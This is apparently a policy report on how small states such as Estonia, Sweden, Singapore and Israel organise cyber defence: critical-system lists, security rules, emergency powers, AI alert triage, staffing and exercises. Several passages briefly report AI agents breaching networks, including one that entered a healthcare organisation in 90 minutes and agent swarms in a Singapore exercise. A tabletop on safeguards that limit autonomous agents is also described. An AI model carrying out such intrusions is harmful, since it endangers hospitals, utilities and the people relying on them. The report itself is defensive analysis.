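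Sweden closed most of its stockpiles after the Cold War and resumed planning for total defence in 2015. Since 2022 it has divided civil preparedness into ten sectors, with agencies assigned to each. Every function now has agencies responsible for it, but one such as paying for medicine depends on health, finance, energy and telecoms, and each agency can reasonably assume that another is responsible for the weak link. The Riksbank, the central bank, took on payments directly. It set July 2026 as the date by which shops should be able to accept cards offline for essential goods, which matters a great deal because few people in Sweden still carry cash.

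Singapore's list is the most precise. Under its Cybersecurity Act of 2018, which covers 11 sectors, an official designates individual computer systems, whereas Finland lists broad functions. A system qualifies if it is necessary for an essential service and its loss would debilitate that service, a test close to Estonia's. A 2024 amendment extended the law to systems owned by outside companies and to some located abroad, which the original law had handled poorly. A list of systems is easier to inspect than a list of functions, but it can miss a function that fails because the connection between its systems breaks, even though each system still works.

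Israel has a 1998 law that lists public bodies whose security the state directs, and since 2002 the state has also directed the computer security of companies such as the electricity utility. The Shin Bet security service supervised them at first, and the civilian cyber authority later took over most of the work. A short list suits a state that expects war at any time, because officials know whom to call, but it can miss a small software company that several of the listed bodies use.

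These lists tend to grow, because a place on them brings money and status and no minister wants to announce that a service is dispensable. Raieste and colleagues want a legal cap but don't say how high it should be. A state could base the cap on how many systems it can rehearse. If a team needs three weeks to prepare, run and review a full rehearsal, it can do about 17 a year. It would need about seven years to cover Estonia's 122 critical systems, and by then the first results would be long out of date. Four teams could do 68 a year and cover every system about once every two years. If the state cannot pay for four teams, or persuade 122 system owners to cooperate with them, it should shorten the list until it can rehearse everything on it.

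## Set security rules and give defenders authority to act within hours

A rehearsed fallback limits the damage after an intruder gets in. To make break-ins rarer, a state also has to set compulsory minimum security controls, have independent auditors check them and let a regulator take unsafe systems out of service. To stop the remaining break-ins before they spread, it has to give defenders legal authority in advance, keep a live map of the country's systems, close unnecessary access from the internet and use AI tools to sort alerts. According to *AI-drivna cyberhot* (2026), a report by the Swedish engineering academy IVA, the central challenge is to shorten the time between a risk arising and somebody dealing with it.

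### Controls that nobody may skip

Most security law is risk-based, meaning that an organisation assesses its own dangers and chooses measures to match. This makes sense because a power station and a school need different protection, but an organisation with poor security is often also poor at assessing it. Raieste and colleagues therefore want a short list of controls that every regulated system must have, and a second list for new or substantially changed systems. A system without the required controls fails, however good the rest of its assessment.

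If the fixed list requires two-step login for administrators, a waterworks has to use it. Under a purely risk-based law, it could skip this step and record that it accepts the risk because only one person has the password. Attackers of every kind, from petty criminals to patient spies, start with the easiest opening that works, such as a default password or an old flaw. Closing these openings forces spies to use rarer techniques that they would rather save.

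Fixed lists of security requirements work badly for old equipment. A pump controller from 2004 may not support two-step login, so the regulator has to allow exceptions. It can give each exception an expiry date and a named owner so that it doesn't become permanent, and require another protection in the meantime, such as disconnecting the controller from the internet.

Rules also need auditors who don't work for the organisation they inspect. Even a small audit can be useful. If a tenth of an organisation's systems lack a required patch, an auditor who checks 20 at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one that lacks it. An organisation that fills in its own questionnaire can answer without checking its systems. Raieste and colleagues want the law to require independent audits, more often for more critical systems, and think a regulator that never penalises anyone helps attackers.

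Their strongest sanction is modelled on aviation, where an authority can ground a fleet. The cyber regulator could issue a time-limited order, subject to quick court review, to suspend one of the few systems the country cannot lose or make its operator switch to a tested fallback. They expect the threat of such an order to matter more than its use. They also want the state to write the tougher standard into its own contracts, since a government is one of the largest customers in any digital economy and suppliers tend to sell the same product to everyone else.

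### The European floor

NIS 2 sets minimum security rules for the six EU members among the nine states. The directive covers mainly medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors. It lists ten kinds of measures, including backups, supply-chain security and multi-factor authentication. It requires multi-factor authentication only "where appropriate", and Raieste and colleagues want to remove that discretion. Organisations must send an early warning of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. These reports help other organisations prepare, but an attack that takes six hours is over before the early warning is due.

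Authorities inspect the most important organisations regularly and the rest only when something suggests a problem. The maximum fine for the first group is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If a company in that group ignores orders, authorities can seek to suspend its licence or bar its chief executive from managing it for a time. These sanctions put pressure on a company over weeks or months. Measures under the Estonian proposal would apply to the dangerous system itself and could take effect the same day.

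EU members have to turn the NIS 2 directive into national law. Sweden did so with a Cybersecurity Act that came into force on 15 January 2026, according to *Policyer för ett starkare cybersäkerhetsarbete* (2026), published by MCF, the country's civil defence agency. The EU's deadline had passed almost fifteen months earlier. Raieste and colleagues want stricter national rules on top of NIS 2 for a handful of systems, partly because a small country can change its own rules faster than 27 countries can change shared ones.

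### Singapore: boards, connected networks and the cloud

Singapore has tightened its rules in stages. In May 2026 the Cyber Security Agency wrote to the boards of all critical information infrastructure owners and told them to review their defences. The Online Citizen's *CSA orders critical infrastructure owners to review cybersecurity as AI threats escalate* (2026) lists what the reviews had to examine: systems exposed to the internet, privileged accounts, cloud services and suppliers, patching and response speed, and the owner's own use of AI. Management had to present its findings to the board or its risk committee, then fix each serious gap or explicitly accept the risk. Recording who accepted a risk makes it harder to blame the IT department later, but owners can still choose to leave a serious gap unfixed.

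In July the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore issued its first revision of the infrastructure code since 2022. The old code called for at least one director who understood cyber risk, and the new one makes the whole board accountable (Lee, 2026, *Singapore tightens rules governing critical services sectors to counter AI cyber threats*). Directors must train at least once a year and receive a threat briefing at least every six months (Rajah & Tann Asia, 2026, *Updates on Cybersecurity Code of Practice for Critical Information Infrastructure*). Boards must also keep a written framework covering how much risk they tolerate and how they would recover, and review it every year (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, 2026, *Cybersecurity Code of Practice for Critical Information Infrastructure to be Updated*).

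The more important change may be that the code now covers ordinary office networks connected to critical systems. Owners must list, segment and patch those networks, and limit accounts to the privileges they need. Computer Weekly's *Singapore to hold CII boards accountable as AI reshapes OT threat landscape* (2026) describes an attacker with no experience of industrial systems who used commercial AI tools against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attacker moved through the office network, found a server connected to the control system, studied the manufacturer's manuals and generated passwords to try. The attempt failed, but a rule that protected only the control system would not have covered most of the attacker's route.

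The code has been in force since July 2026, but owners have until 29 July 2027 to meet most of the new provisions, and auditors cannot fail them on those provisions before then. By the end of 2027, owners must also hold the top level of the Cyber Trust mark, a national certificate covering 22 areas of security, for the systems that support their business.

The agency plans a separate code for critical systems hosted in the cloud, with guides written together with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The code will bind the system's owner, who must then get the cloud company to cooperate. A water utility has little bargaining power over a company that size. On 7 October, Parliament passed a bill that regulates the providers directly by licensing major cloud services and data centres. MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026) says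 the licences are meant to make both more secure and resilient. *Major data centres, cloud providers could be fined up to $1m* (Lee, 2026) reports the maximum penalty. A million Singapore dollars is a small sum for the largest providers, so the regulator's main leverage will be the licence.

### A live map and fewer ways in

Defenders need to know which systems have a newly discovered flaw, and they cannot learn this from rules written in advance. Raieste and colleagues propose a live map of the country's digital systems that records what each one does, who owns it, who supplies it and where it is exposed. The map would cover far more than the register of top-tier functions. Software would keep it current by reading code and network traffic, because a map drawn by hand is out of date a day later.

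When a manufacturer announces a flaw in a remote-access product, an analyst in the national centre can use a map to list every organisation that runs the vulnerable version, rule out those that attackers can't reach from the internet, and start with the hospitals among the rest. Without a map, the centre has to email hundreds of organisations and wait for replies. Speed matters because a group that the security company Dragos calls Sylvanite turned published flaws in one maker's remote-access software into working attacks within 48 hours, according to Computer Weekly.

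The map would also save an intruder the months that reconnaissance used to take, so the state has to protect it as heavily as the systems it shows. One sensible precaution is to let each sector's analysts see only their own part and allow very few people to search all of it.

The map also shows which systems the country could switch off. Raieste and colleagues consider a system with no owner ready for retirement. They want the regulator to cap the number of internet-facing entry points and privileged accounts at each organisation it supervises, and to lower the cap each year. If a hospital has 60 entry points and its cap falls by a fifth a year, it will have about 31 after three years. The case for removing entry points has grown stronger, because Dragos found that 26% of the industrial security advisories it reviewed had neither a patch nor another remedy on the day they were announced.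 Closing the entry point is the only quick protection against those flaws, as it is against zero-days.

A cap on entry points can backfire, though. A hospital can meet it by routing ten services through one remote-access gateway, which is easier to watch but lets an attacker reach all ten through a single flaw. Sylvanite exploited this kind of product. Inspectors would need to check which services each entry point leads to, as well as count the entry points.

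### Authority granted in advance

A defender who knows where the intruder is may still lack the legal authority to act. Pre-delegated authority is a legal power granted in advance that lets defenders act at once and be reviewed afterwards. To illustrate how much time this saves, suppose an attacker needs six hours to get from a first foothold to the accounts that control a regional hospital system, and the first alert appears as soon as the attacker gets in. Six hours is realistic, since the fastest run on AISI's hardest cyber range took slightly less.

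| Step | Ordinary approval, hours | Pre-authorised, hours |
|---|---|---|
| Alert reaches an analyst | 1 | 1 |
| Analyst confirms the intrusion | 1 | 1 |
| Lawyers check whether the centre may act | 4 | 0 |
| The system's owner agrees | 3 | 0 |
| A senior official signs | 2 | 0 |
| Technicians cut off the intruder | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 3 |

The attacker finishes in six hours. With ordinary approval, the defenders take twelve hours, nine of them spent getting permission, and the lawyers finish just as the attacker does. With advance authority, the defenders finish in three hours. Better technology could not make the ordinary process fast enough, because even if the analysts and technicians worked instantly, the defenders would finish three hours after the attacker.

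Authority to act quickly cannot make up for late detection. In the example, even the three-hour chain is too late if the first alert comes four hours after the break-in. Spies often go unnoticed for months, so saving nine hours would make little difference against them. Cutting off a spy at once can even be a mistake, because it warns the spy, who may have other ways in that investigators have yet to find. Defenders should therefore have the authority to watch an intruder as well as remove one.

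Raieste and colleagues would confine the power to systems inside the country and to specific conditions written into law. Data-protection rules would apply in full, and defenders would practise using the powers in joint exercises. A workable rule might let the national centre block outside traffic to a system for up to 24 hours if attackers are already exploiting the same flaw elsewhere and the owner has not responded within an hour. The owner would then know who can act, when and for how long, and a judge would have definite terms to review. Raieste and colleagues prefer a contract where the owner will agree to the same terms. A contract avoids a dispute over state power but covers only the organisations that sign.

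Of the nine states, Singapore and Israel have gone furthest. Singapore's Cybersecurity Act of 2018 lets the commissioner order remedial action in a serious incident, such as no longer using an affected computer, and the minister has broader emergency powers. Israel's temporary law of December 2023 lets authorised officials give binding instructions to hosting and digital-service companies during severe attacks. The Knesset has since extended it, but Israel still has no permanent law.

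Sweden has concentrated information and people in one place but given it little power to command. The country's civil defence agency handed its cyber operations to the signals intelligence agency, FRA, on 1 July 2026, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *The cyber operations have been consolidated at FRA*. Swedish secrecy rules apply between government agencies as well as towards the public, so an agency that knows of an attack may not be free to tell another. The Swedish Government's April bill, *Lagändringar för ett stärkt nationellt cybersäkerhetscenter* (2026), aimed to strengthen the legal basis of the national cybersecurity centre. An ordinance in force since 15 July (Swedish Government, 2026) requires FRA and its partner agencies to share information within the centre's work, and to exchange knowledge and skills when an attack may cause significant damage.

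On 9 July the government also told the centre to coordinate national work to prevent, detect and handle AI-driven threats, and made it the contact point for companies that build advanced models. It did so because, according to *Uppdrag till Försvarets radioanstalt att samordna och stärka samhällets arbete med cybersäkerhet* (Swedish Government, 2026), existing procedures for analysing and ranking software flaws struggle to keep up with the number of new ones. The centre had until 13 November to report orally and propose next steps within its expected budget. The assignment does not let the centre order a company to disconnect a system. In the example above, Sweden's changes would shorten the lawyers' four hours, since fewer people would have to ask whether they may talk to each other, but the owner would still have to agree.

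### What AI tools may decide alone

Three hours may still be too slow. The AI agent that got into an Argentine healthcare organisation took 90 minutes, and *Annual Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise features AI cyberthreats for the first time* (Kong, 2026) describes a Singaporean exercise against hundreds of agents able to take over a simulated network within hours. Software could respond faster by detecting and cutting off attacks without human involvement, but whether that is safe depends mostly on how rare attacks are.

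A hypothetical national system examines a million events a day, such as logins and file transfers, of which 10 are real attacks. Its detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events.

- True alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9, or about 10.
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001, or about 1,000.

About 10 of the 1,010 daily alarms are real, or roughly 1%. If an analyst needs ten minutes per alarm, checking them all takes 168 hours of work a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Catching every attack would add only one true alarm every ten days, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would remove 900 false alarms a day. Buyers should therefore ask suppliers about false alarms first.

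A second, different check can remove most false alarms. If it confirms 99% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones, 9.8 true alarms and 10 false ones remain. In practice the gain is smaller, because both checks may flag the same harmless event, such as a hospital's unusual midnight backup.

Since most alarms are false, software should act alone only where a mistake costs little and someone can quickly undo it. Raieste and colleagues likewise limit automatic containment to low-consequence incidents, under rules set beforehand. One possible division is:

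| Action | Harm if the alarm is false | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Make a user log in again | A few minutes lost | Software |
| Block one outside address for an hour | Some visitors cannot connect | Software |
| Disconnect one office laptop | One person stops work | Software, with a prompt human check |
| Disconnect a hospital ward | Treatment delayed, possible injury | Duty officer with pre-delegated authority |
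| Stop payments between banks | Harm across the country | Central bank |

A thousand unnecessary logins a day, at five minutes each, would take up about 83 hours of work nationwide, which is tolerable if requiring logins stops ten attacks. Unnecessarily disconnecting hospital wards a thousand times would be worse than most attacks. An adversary who learned what triggers a disconnection could also cause one on purpose. Limiting how many automatic actions the software may take in an hour would contain the damage, although the software would also reach that limit during a large real attack.

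Alarms are more reliable when they draw on information from several organisations. Suppose a strange login pattern appears by chance at any one telecoms company on one night in a hundred. If these chance appearances are independent, the pattern will appear at four companies on the same night once in a hundred million nights. UNC3886 attacked all four of Singapore's large operators, so comparing their records early might have helped reveal the attack. A software update installed by all four could produce the same pattern, so someone has to rule that out.

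Singapore has begun to share such evidence before anyone has proved an attack. Darren Teo, who runs the defence ministry's Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies (CSIT), calls it "weak signals" (Devaraj, 2026). The government also shares classified threat intelligence with infrastructure owners. Recipients come under the Official Secrets Act, and officials redact details that could affect national security or foreign relations, according to a parliamentary answer from the digital ministry (MDDI, 2025). Owners stay accountable for the outcome. This is awkward for a company if officials have removed the most useful line from a warning, or if a foreign contractor runs its network and may not be allowed to see the warning.

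CSIT has also built an intrusion detector that runs in selected critical systems, and officials plan to extend it to all 11 sectors. It appears to be NEMOS, which CSIT (2025) describes as drawing on the centre's own knowledge of skilled attackers. A small state that builds its own detector can look for the methods its adversaries use, which a foreign product may not cover. A grant scheme also pays up to 70% of the cost of private projects that test AI for defence, such as scanning code. It runs until the end of February 2027, and the agency has promised to publish inconclusive findings as well as successes. The inconclusive findings would help other small states more than another list of successful pilots.

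Sweden is earlier in the process. On 3 September the government asked FRA, with support from the armed forces, to study AI-supported national protection and begin a pilot. *Uppdrag till Försvarets radioanstalt och Försvarsmakten* (Swedish Government, 2026) suggests that the pilot could use AI to find vulnerabilities in important organisations and test their defences. FRA should design the pilot so that it could later serve a large number of these organisations. An interim report was due on 30 October and the final one is due on 29 January 2027. Finding vulnerabilities is a good place to start, because a false alarm wastes an engineer's time but doesn't disconnect anyone. Funding is a concern, because FRA has to do all this within existing budgets, and a service for many organisations needs people to explain the findings to those without security staff, such as some municipalities.

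Britain's Cyber Shield, which the Swedish decision cites as a model, would use autonomous and semi-autonomous AI systems to prevent, detect and handle attacks. Israel announced a similar national system, Cyber Dome, in 2022, which would combine data from many sources and use AI to find and stop attacks. The name recalls Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, but malicious logins are much harder to recognise than rockets. Outsiders have little basis for judging how much of the Israeli system works as intended. The Swedish and Singaporean announcements do not include error rates either, and without them planners cannot tell which actions the tools could safely take alone.

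### In force and still to come

The announcements are easy to mistake for working defences. By early December 2026 the position was as follows.

| Place | In force or in use | Planned or not yet binding |
|---|---|---|
| EU | NIS 2, through national laws | Commission's action plan on AI and cybersecurity |
| Estonia | Public log of who has viewed a citizen's data | Power to ground systems and wider pre-delegated authority, both proposals |
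| Sweden | Cybersecurity Act; duty to share information; coordination task at FRA | AI-supported protection, at the study and pilot stage |
| Singapore | Board reviews; revised code; classified intelligence sharing; detector in selected systems | Most new code duties (July 2027); top certification (end of 2027); cloud code; detector in all sectors; cloud and data-centre licences |
| Israel | Temporary powers over hosting and digital-service companies | Permanent cyber law; full extent of Cyber Dome unclear |

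Announcing a plan may change little. For example, the Swedish Government welcomed the Commission's plan but noted that it is not binding legislation and has no immediate effect on Swedish rules or budgets.

### Surveillance

Defenders who watch networks for attacks also see what ordinary people do on them. Sweden has put its cyber centre inside the agency that intercepts foreign communications, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2021 that Swedish law on that interception lacked adequate safeguards. In Singapore, infrastructure owners, including telecoms companies, must help install a detection system built by a defence ministry centre.

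Raieste and colleagues take the danger of overreach seriously because it would give the attacker a political victory by supporting claims that the Estonian state spies on its citizens. They want defensive tools to have no unnecessary surveillance features, because nobody can misuse data that was never collected. They also want independent inspectors with a legal right to examine every tool that affects citizens, but would let them only recommend that the state suspend a tool. A ministry responding to a cyber campaign could easily ignore that advice, so inspectors who can order a suspension, subject to appeal, would be a stronger check. Since 2017, a log has shown Estonians who has looked at their records, but it covers government registers and does not show what a network detector has collected.

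A state can reduce the problem by having its detectors read the time, size and destination of connections instead of the messages themselves. These details often reveal an intruder, but they also reveal a lot about a person's life, so short storage periods still matter.

### Compliance on paper

Boards can satisfy many rules with documents alone. A company can adopt a cyber resilience framework, review it every year and still take six weeks to patch a server. Singapore's May reviews are open to this criticism. When opposition MP Louis Chua asked in parliament what Singapore's partnerships with AI companies had achieved, including whether any vulnerabilities had already been fixed, the minister's reported reply described wider trends and meetings with company leaders but gave no count of flaws fixed.

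Inspectors should audit companies' security performance. They can time how long a company takes to remove a test account, check the age of the oldest unpatched flaw on an exposed system, or call the duty officer at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and ask who may disconnect the payroll server. Companies can prepare for these tests, but doing so improves their security. Documents still have one use, because a director who has signed a decision to accept a known risk has a personal reason to ask about it again.

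### Wrong shutdowns

An aircraft is safe on the ground, but a regulator who suspends a hospital's records system over a dangerous flaw may hurt more patients than an attacker would have. Raieste and colleagues recognise this and offer a forced switch to a tested fallback as the alternative to suspension. But few of Estonia's critical systems could run from abroad by June, and planners have not rehearsed many fallbacks of any kind. The regulator can therefore suspend a system safely only where the earlier work on fallbacks is complete. Elsewhere, it can isolate part of the system or order the owner to keep it running under watch while technicians make repairs.

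Security tools can themselves cause shutdowns. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. If Singapore runs one detector in all 11 sectors, or Sweden scales up one service for hundreds of organisations, a single bad update could do similar damage nationally. Installing each update in a few organisations first and waiting a day before installing it elsewhere would prevent most of that damage. The delay is acceptable for a routine update but harder to accept when the update protects against an attack in progress.

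If the national centre wrongly disconnects a dairy for a day and the milk spoils, the dairy will want compensation. If the state promises in advance to compensate owners for such mistakes, they will be more willing to accept the centre's power to disconnect them, and officials will be less afraid to use it. Courts can then focus on whether the defenders followed the conditions in the law, without having to decide whether they guessed right.

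### Small firms

An audit's fixed cost takes up a larger share of a small company's turnover. If an audit costs €40,000, a company with a turnover of €300 million spends about 0.01% of it, and a company with €3 million spends 1.3%. For this reason, NIS 2 leaves out most companies with fewer than 50 employees, but attackers still target them. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA's Initiatives to Strengthen Singapore's Cyber Defences Amid an AI-Driven Threat Landscape* (2026), smaller firms still suffer disproportionately from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until it pays. Reported ransomware cases in Singapore rose from 159 in 2024 to 165 in 2025.

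Singapore subsidises up to 70% of the cost of security advice for eligible small firms and supports a centre that checks their defences and helps them recover. Both are useful, but participation is low, and a subsidy mainly reaches owners who are already thinking about security. By early 2026 a little over 800 organisations held at least one certificate under the agency's basic scheme, in a country with some 300,000 companies.

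Governments can instead place the duty on the few companies that make what small firms buy. All home routers sold in Singapore must meet the second level of the country's security label by the end of 2027, so small shops will get safer routers without any paperwork. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act does the same for most products with digital parts, and its main duties begin in December 2027. Neither rule would cover the old freezer controllers that attackers exploited in November, because both apply to new products and not to equipment that a shop bought ten years ago. A grant to replace that equipment would probably help the shop more than any audit.

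## Train enough people and test them in exercises

Fallbacks, inspections and national maps all need people to run them, and a small country has few to choose from. As an illustration, if one analyst covers about 32 of the 168 hours in a week after leave, illness and training, each seat on a round-the-clock duty desk takes just over five people. If 20 ministries and utilities each staffed two seats, they would need 210 analysts, while one shared centre with ten seats would need 53.

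Raieste and colleagues want the state to plan its cyber workforce with one forecast and one budget, so that ministries stop bidding against each other for the same people. They would size that workforce to the measured threat, as armies size their reserves, and publish the result. They don't say how many people any part of the plan needs. The number of attempted attacks is a poor measure of the threat, so the hours staff spend on real incidents would be a better guide.

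### Six layers, from schoolchildren to allies

The Estonian doctrine divides the workforce into six layers: citizens, students, professionals, reservists, support for small organisations, and specialists shared with allies.

Citizens mainly need to learn to check where a message came from before believing it. A model can write flawless Estonian and imitate a minister's voice, so people can no longer rely on clumsy wording to spot a fraud. A valid signature or a ministry's known website is harder to fake.

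This training protects small organisations better than large ones. Suppose one employee in a hundred falls for a well-made phishing message, and training cuts that to one in two hundred. In an office of 50 people, the chance that at least one person falls for it drops from 39% to 22%. In a hospital with 1,000 staff, it drops from almost 100% to 99%. The hospital still has to assume that somebody will fall for it, so it must limit what a stolen password can open.

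Universities and vocational schools supply the second layer. Raieste and colleagues would put security courses into engineering, law and public administration as well as into specialist degrees. That makes sense because lawyers and senior officials can delay a response longer than technicians do. Under the doctrine, the state should also pay teachers to spend time inside the agencies they teach about, so that courses keep up with attackers' methods.

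The professionals include the national response team, regulators, forensic investigators and the people who design secure systems. Reservists join them in an emergency.

Many small businesses that fall under Estonia's cybersecurity law have no IT manager, let alone a security officer, according to the Estonian Ministry of Defence's *Cyber security*. CR14, the foundation that runs Estonia's cyber ranges, won funding in 2024 for a platform to train small firms' IT specialists, but a firm with no IT specialist needs a service that does the work for it, or at least someone to call. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency launched a helpline for organisations in October 2026.

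Allies share experts with the rarest skills. If nine states each need an expert in testing AI systems for 25 days a year, none can justify hiring one full-time, but together they need 225 days, which is a full-time job. States can also share equipment. The Estonian defence ministry, CR14, Tallinn University of Technology and a Norwegian university built the Open Cyber Range, where organisations can design and run their own exercises. Its software is open-source, so another small state could use it without paying for a licence.

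### Four ways to build a reserve

A reserve gives a state skilled people whom it could not afford to employ all year. The table compares how five of the nine states find and keep them.

| State | Way in | Full-time service | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Conscripts who pass an IT test; volunteer specialists | 11 months for conscripts | Military reserve or volunteer unit |
| Finland | Conscripts selected for cyber posts | 165, 255 or 347 days | Reserve of roughly 900,000, all skills |
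| Sweden | Conscripts selected for a cyber course | Up to 15 months | Wartime post |
| Singapore | National service | Two years | Up to 40 days a year over ten years |
| Israel | Tests before call-up | About three years for men, two for women, longer in some technical units | Reserve duty, often alongside a job in industry |

Estonia uses both conscripts and volunteers for cyber defence. A cyber conscript spends ten weeks on infantry training, 11 on a basic cyber course and 18 on an internship. Cyber Command, which has run the defence ministry's networks since 2018, teaches the conscripts and then supervises their work during the internship. The Cyber Defence Unit, founded in 2011, is part of the Defence League, a volunteer defence organisation, and recruits specialists who already work in IT. The state doesn't have to train these volunteers, but it can ask only for the time they can spare.

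Finland's strength is its large reserve, about a sixth of the population. But a reservist's military record shows only what they could do at 19. Someone who served as a truck driver may run a bank's network at 35, so the armed forces have to keep asking reservists about their civilian skills. Sweden began training cyber soldiers in 2020 with the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. Norway educates career officers at a military school for cyber engineers near Lillehammer. Denmark lengthened ordinary conscription from four months to 11 in 2026, which leaves time for a course as long as Estonia's.

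Singapore gets far more time from each person. If a two-year conscript had 21 weeks of initial training, as in Estonia, about 83 weeks would be left for work, more than four times the length of the Estonian internship. Yearly call-ups help keep skills from fading, although employers can lose staff for up to eight working weeks. Most cyber personnel belong to the Digital and Intelligence Service (DIS), which became the fourth branch of the armed forces in 2022. MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records that the DIS merged the military's cybersecurity units into one Defence Cyber Command in 2025. The fact sheet also covers Sectoral Cyber Defence Teams. Organising defenders by sector is sensible, because someone who knows hospital systems may not understand those in a power station. CNA's *SAF's Digital and Intelligence Service launches new training command* (2026) reports that the DIS added a training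 command in November 2026, and that the command's development chief said training methods must keep changing with the threat.

Israel selects people earliest. Its armed forces look for talent in secondary schools and send many of the best recruits to Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, whose size the government does not publish. A 21-year-old may leave with experience that civilians elsewhere get at 30. Many veterans join or found security companies, which later supply the state with tools and reservists. The model needs a large security industry, a military that gives conscripts serious work and, in practice, constant real adversaries. Talent has not protected Israel from bad judgement, however. The *New York Times* reported that an analyst in Unit 8200 warned in July 2023 that Hamas was rehearsing a mass attack, and that a senior officer dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

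A state that needs help within a year should start with volunteers, because conscription takes several years to produce experienced people. Neither approach quickly produces someone who can lead the response to a national incident, so the state also has to keep the few professionals who can.

### Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise, November 2026

The DIS and Singapore's Cyber Security Agency have run the Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise every year since 2022. MINDEF (2022) lists the water agency PUB, the telecoms company Singtel, the train operator SMRT and several power companies in its account of the first exercise. In 2024, more than 200 people defended simulated infrastructure against live attacks, including a cloud system for the first time, according to MINDEF's *Over 200 Participants Tackle Cyber Threats at Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise 2024* (2024). The 2025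 exercise covered all 11 critical sectors. SUTD's *Cyber-Defence Exercise Incorporates Real Combat Intelligence for Realistic Training* (2025) reports that organisers used intelligence from real cyber operations and invited companies to help write the scenarios. Defenders also began using AI that year, according to Quek's *AI Joins the Fight in National Cyber Defence Exercise* (2025).

In November 2026 the organisers gave AI to the attackers too, and the defenders faced the hundreds of agents mentioned earlier. AI tools also helped the defenders prepare, according to Kong. The number of agents may matter more than their speed. Two hundred defenders would outnumber 20 human attackers ten to one, but 400 agents (again an illustration) would outnumber the defenders two to one and force them to choose which alarms to ignore. A small country would face this problem in a large campaign, and ordinary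 exercises rarely create it.

The agents could take the network within hours, which is a measure of the attack. The defenders' performance is how many services they kept running, how long they took to notice each intrusion and how often they disconnected something harmless. Singapore would help other small states by publishing those figures every year, even if the first ones looked bad.

### Locked Shields, April 2026

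The CCDCOE in Tallinn runs the Locked Shields exercise every year. Each team plays a rapid-reaction force sent to help an invented country whose networks are under attack. The organisers supply the attackers, who target every team. The teams have to keep services running, but they also earn points for investigating the attacks, giving legal advice and answering the press, so a technically excellent team can still lose.

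The 2026 exercise ran from 20 to 24 April with more than 4,000 participants from 41 nations, according to MINDEF's *Digital and Intelligence Service Concludes Participation in Multinational Exercise Locked Shields 2026* (2026). Singapore's Defence Cyber Command and the Latvian National Guard's cyber unit led a joint team that included Singaporean reservists and, for the first time, staff from the agencies responsible for home affairs, energy and telecoms. MINDEF gives no score for the team, and its commanders describe the benefits as new knowledge and better cooperation. Including the energy regulator may be the most useful change, because its officials would have to talk to soldiers in a real attack and might otherwise never have met them.

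Small states scored well in earlier years. Finland won in 2022, a Swedish–Icelandic team in 2023, a team from Latvia and NATO in 2024 and a German–Singaporean team in 2025. These wins are good evidence that a small country can assemble a first-class team for a week, but they don't show how many such teams it has or whether the best one could keep going for a month. Joint teams also make it impossible to tell how either partner would have done alone.

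Similar exercises give Singapore partners it does not have by treaty. In February 2026 it hosted Defence Cyber Marvel, a British-led exercise with over 2,500 people from 29 nations, in which the DIS formed a team with British forces, according to MINDEF's *Singapore's Digital and Intelligence Service Participates in Multilateral Cyber Defence Exercise* (2026). In July, CNA's *Singapore warns technology becoming 'actor in its own right'* (2026) reported that Singapore also planned to host the first Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) Regional Cyber Exercise.

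The Tallinn centre also uses AI in its offensive training. Kovacs (2026), in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*, reports that the November edition of Crossed Swords, which combines offensive cyber operations with physical ones, used AI agents and Daybreak, an OpenAI system. People who have directed such agents should be better at anticipating what an attacker's agents will do when they return to defensive work.

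### The October tabletop

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through a scenario without touching live systems. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency and Google held one on AI agents in October 2026, during the country's annual cybersecurity conference. Policymakers, infrastructure leaders and AI safety experts examined the risks of autonomous agents and discussed system-level safeguards, which limit what an agent can reach or do instead of relying on the model to behave well. For example, a system might require a person to approve payments.

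The agency's summary reports a modest outcome, opportunities for international collaboration. Even so, a tabletop exercise is an inexpensive way to find out whether anyone knows who may switch off an AI agent partway through a job. Google has knowledge that officials lack, but it also sells AI agents, so a government should hold a second discussion without suppliers, in which the supplier's own system fails.

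### Whether AI tools reduce the need for specialists

AI tools save work on routine alarms. In the hypothetical national system described earlier, a second automatic check cut the daily work from 21 people's shifts to a little over three hours. But attacks can come at any time, and staffing even one seat around the clock still takes five people. A small state's minimum staff therefore shrinks much less than its workload.

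AI may not reduce the workload either. If tools cut the staff time spent on each incident by 80% while incidents rise tenfold, the state needs twice as many people to handle them. AI also creates work by making more projects feasible. Raieste and colleagues think it can cut the time needed to modernise old government software from years to months by reading undocumented code and writing and testing fixes. Ministries may then start projects they had put off for a decade, and each one needs somebody who knows what the old system was supposed to do.

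The effect on beginners is more worrying, because new analysts learn by sorting routine alarms, the work that software takes over first. A centre that stops hiring beginners saves money now but will have nobody to promote in five years. A centre could instead let trainees handle a share of real alarms and compare their answers with the software's, or have them practise against simulated attacks on a cyber range.

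AI probably reduces the number of people needed per alarm but increases demand for experienced staff, at least while attacks are growing. An exercise could test this judgement by giving AI tools to only half the teams and varying team sizes. If ten people with the tools did as well as 20 without, a finance ministry could use that result when setting staff budgets.

### Reservists counted twice

The best candidates for a cyber reserve usually already have jobs defending an organisation's systems. Suppose a state has 300 reservists and 60% work for banks, hospitals, power companies or telecoms operators. In a nationwide attack campaign those employers need their staff, which leaves 120. If a tenth of these are ill or abroad, the reserve has 108 people. The state may have planned for 300, and AI makes that mistake more serious, because an attacker who can use it to work on many targets at once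 is more likely to hit all the reservists' employers in the same week.

A military call-up can take security staff away from the companies they protect. When Israel called up about 300,000 reservists in October 2023, by common estimates 10% to 15% of its technology workers left their jobs to serve, including people who ran security at private companies.

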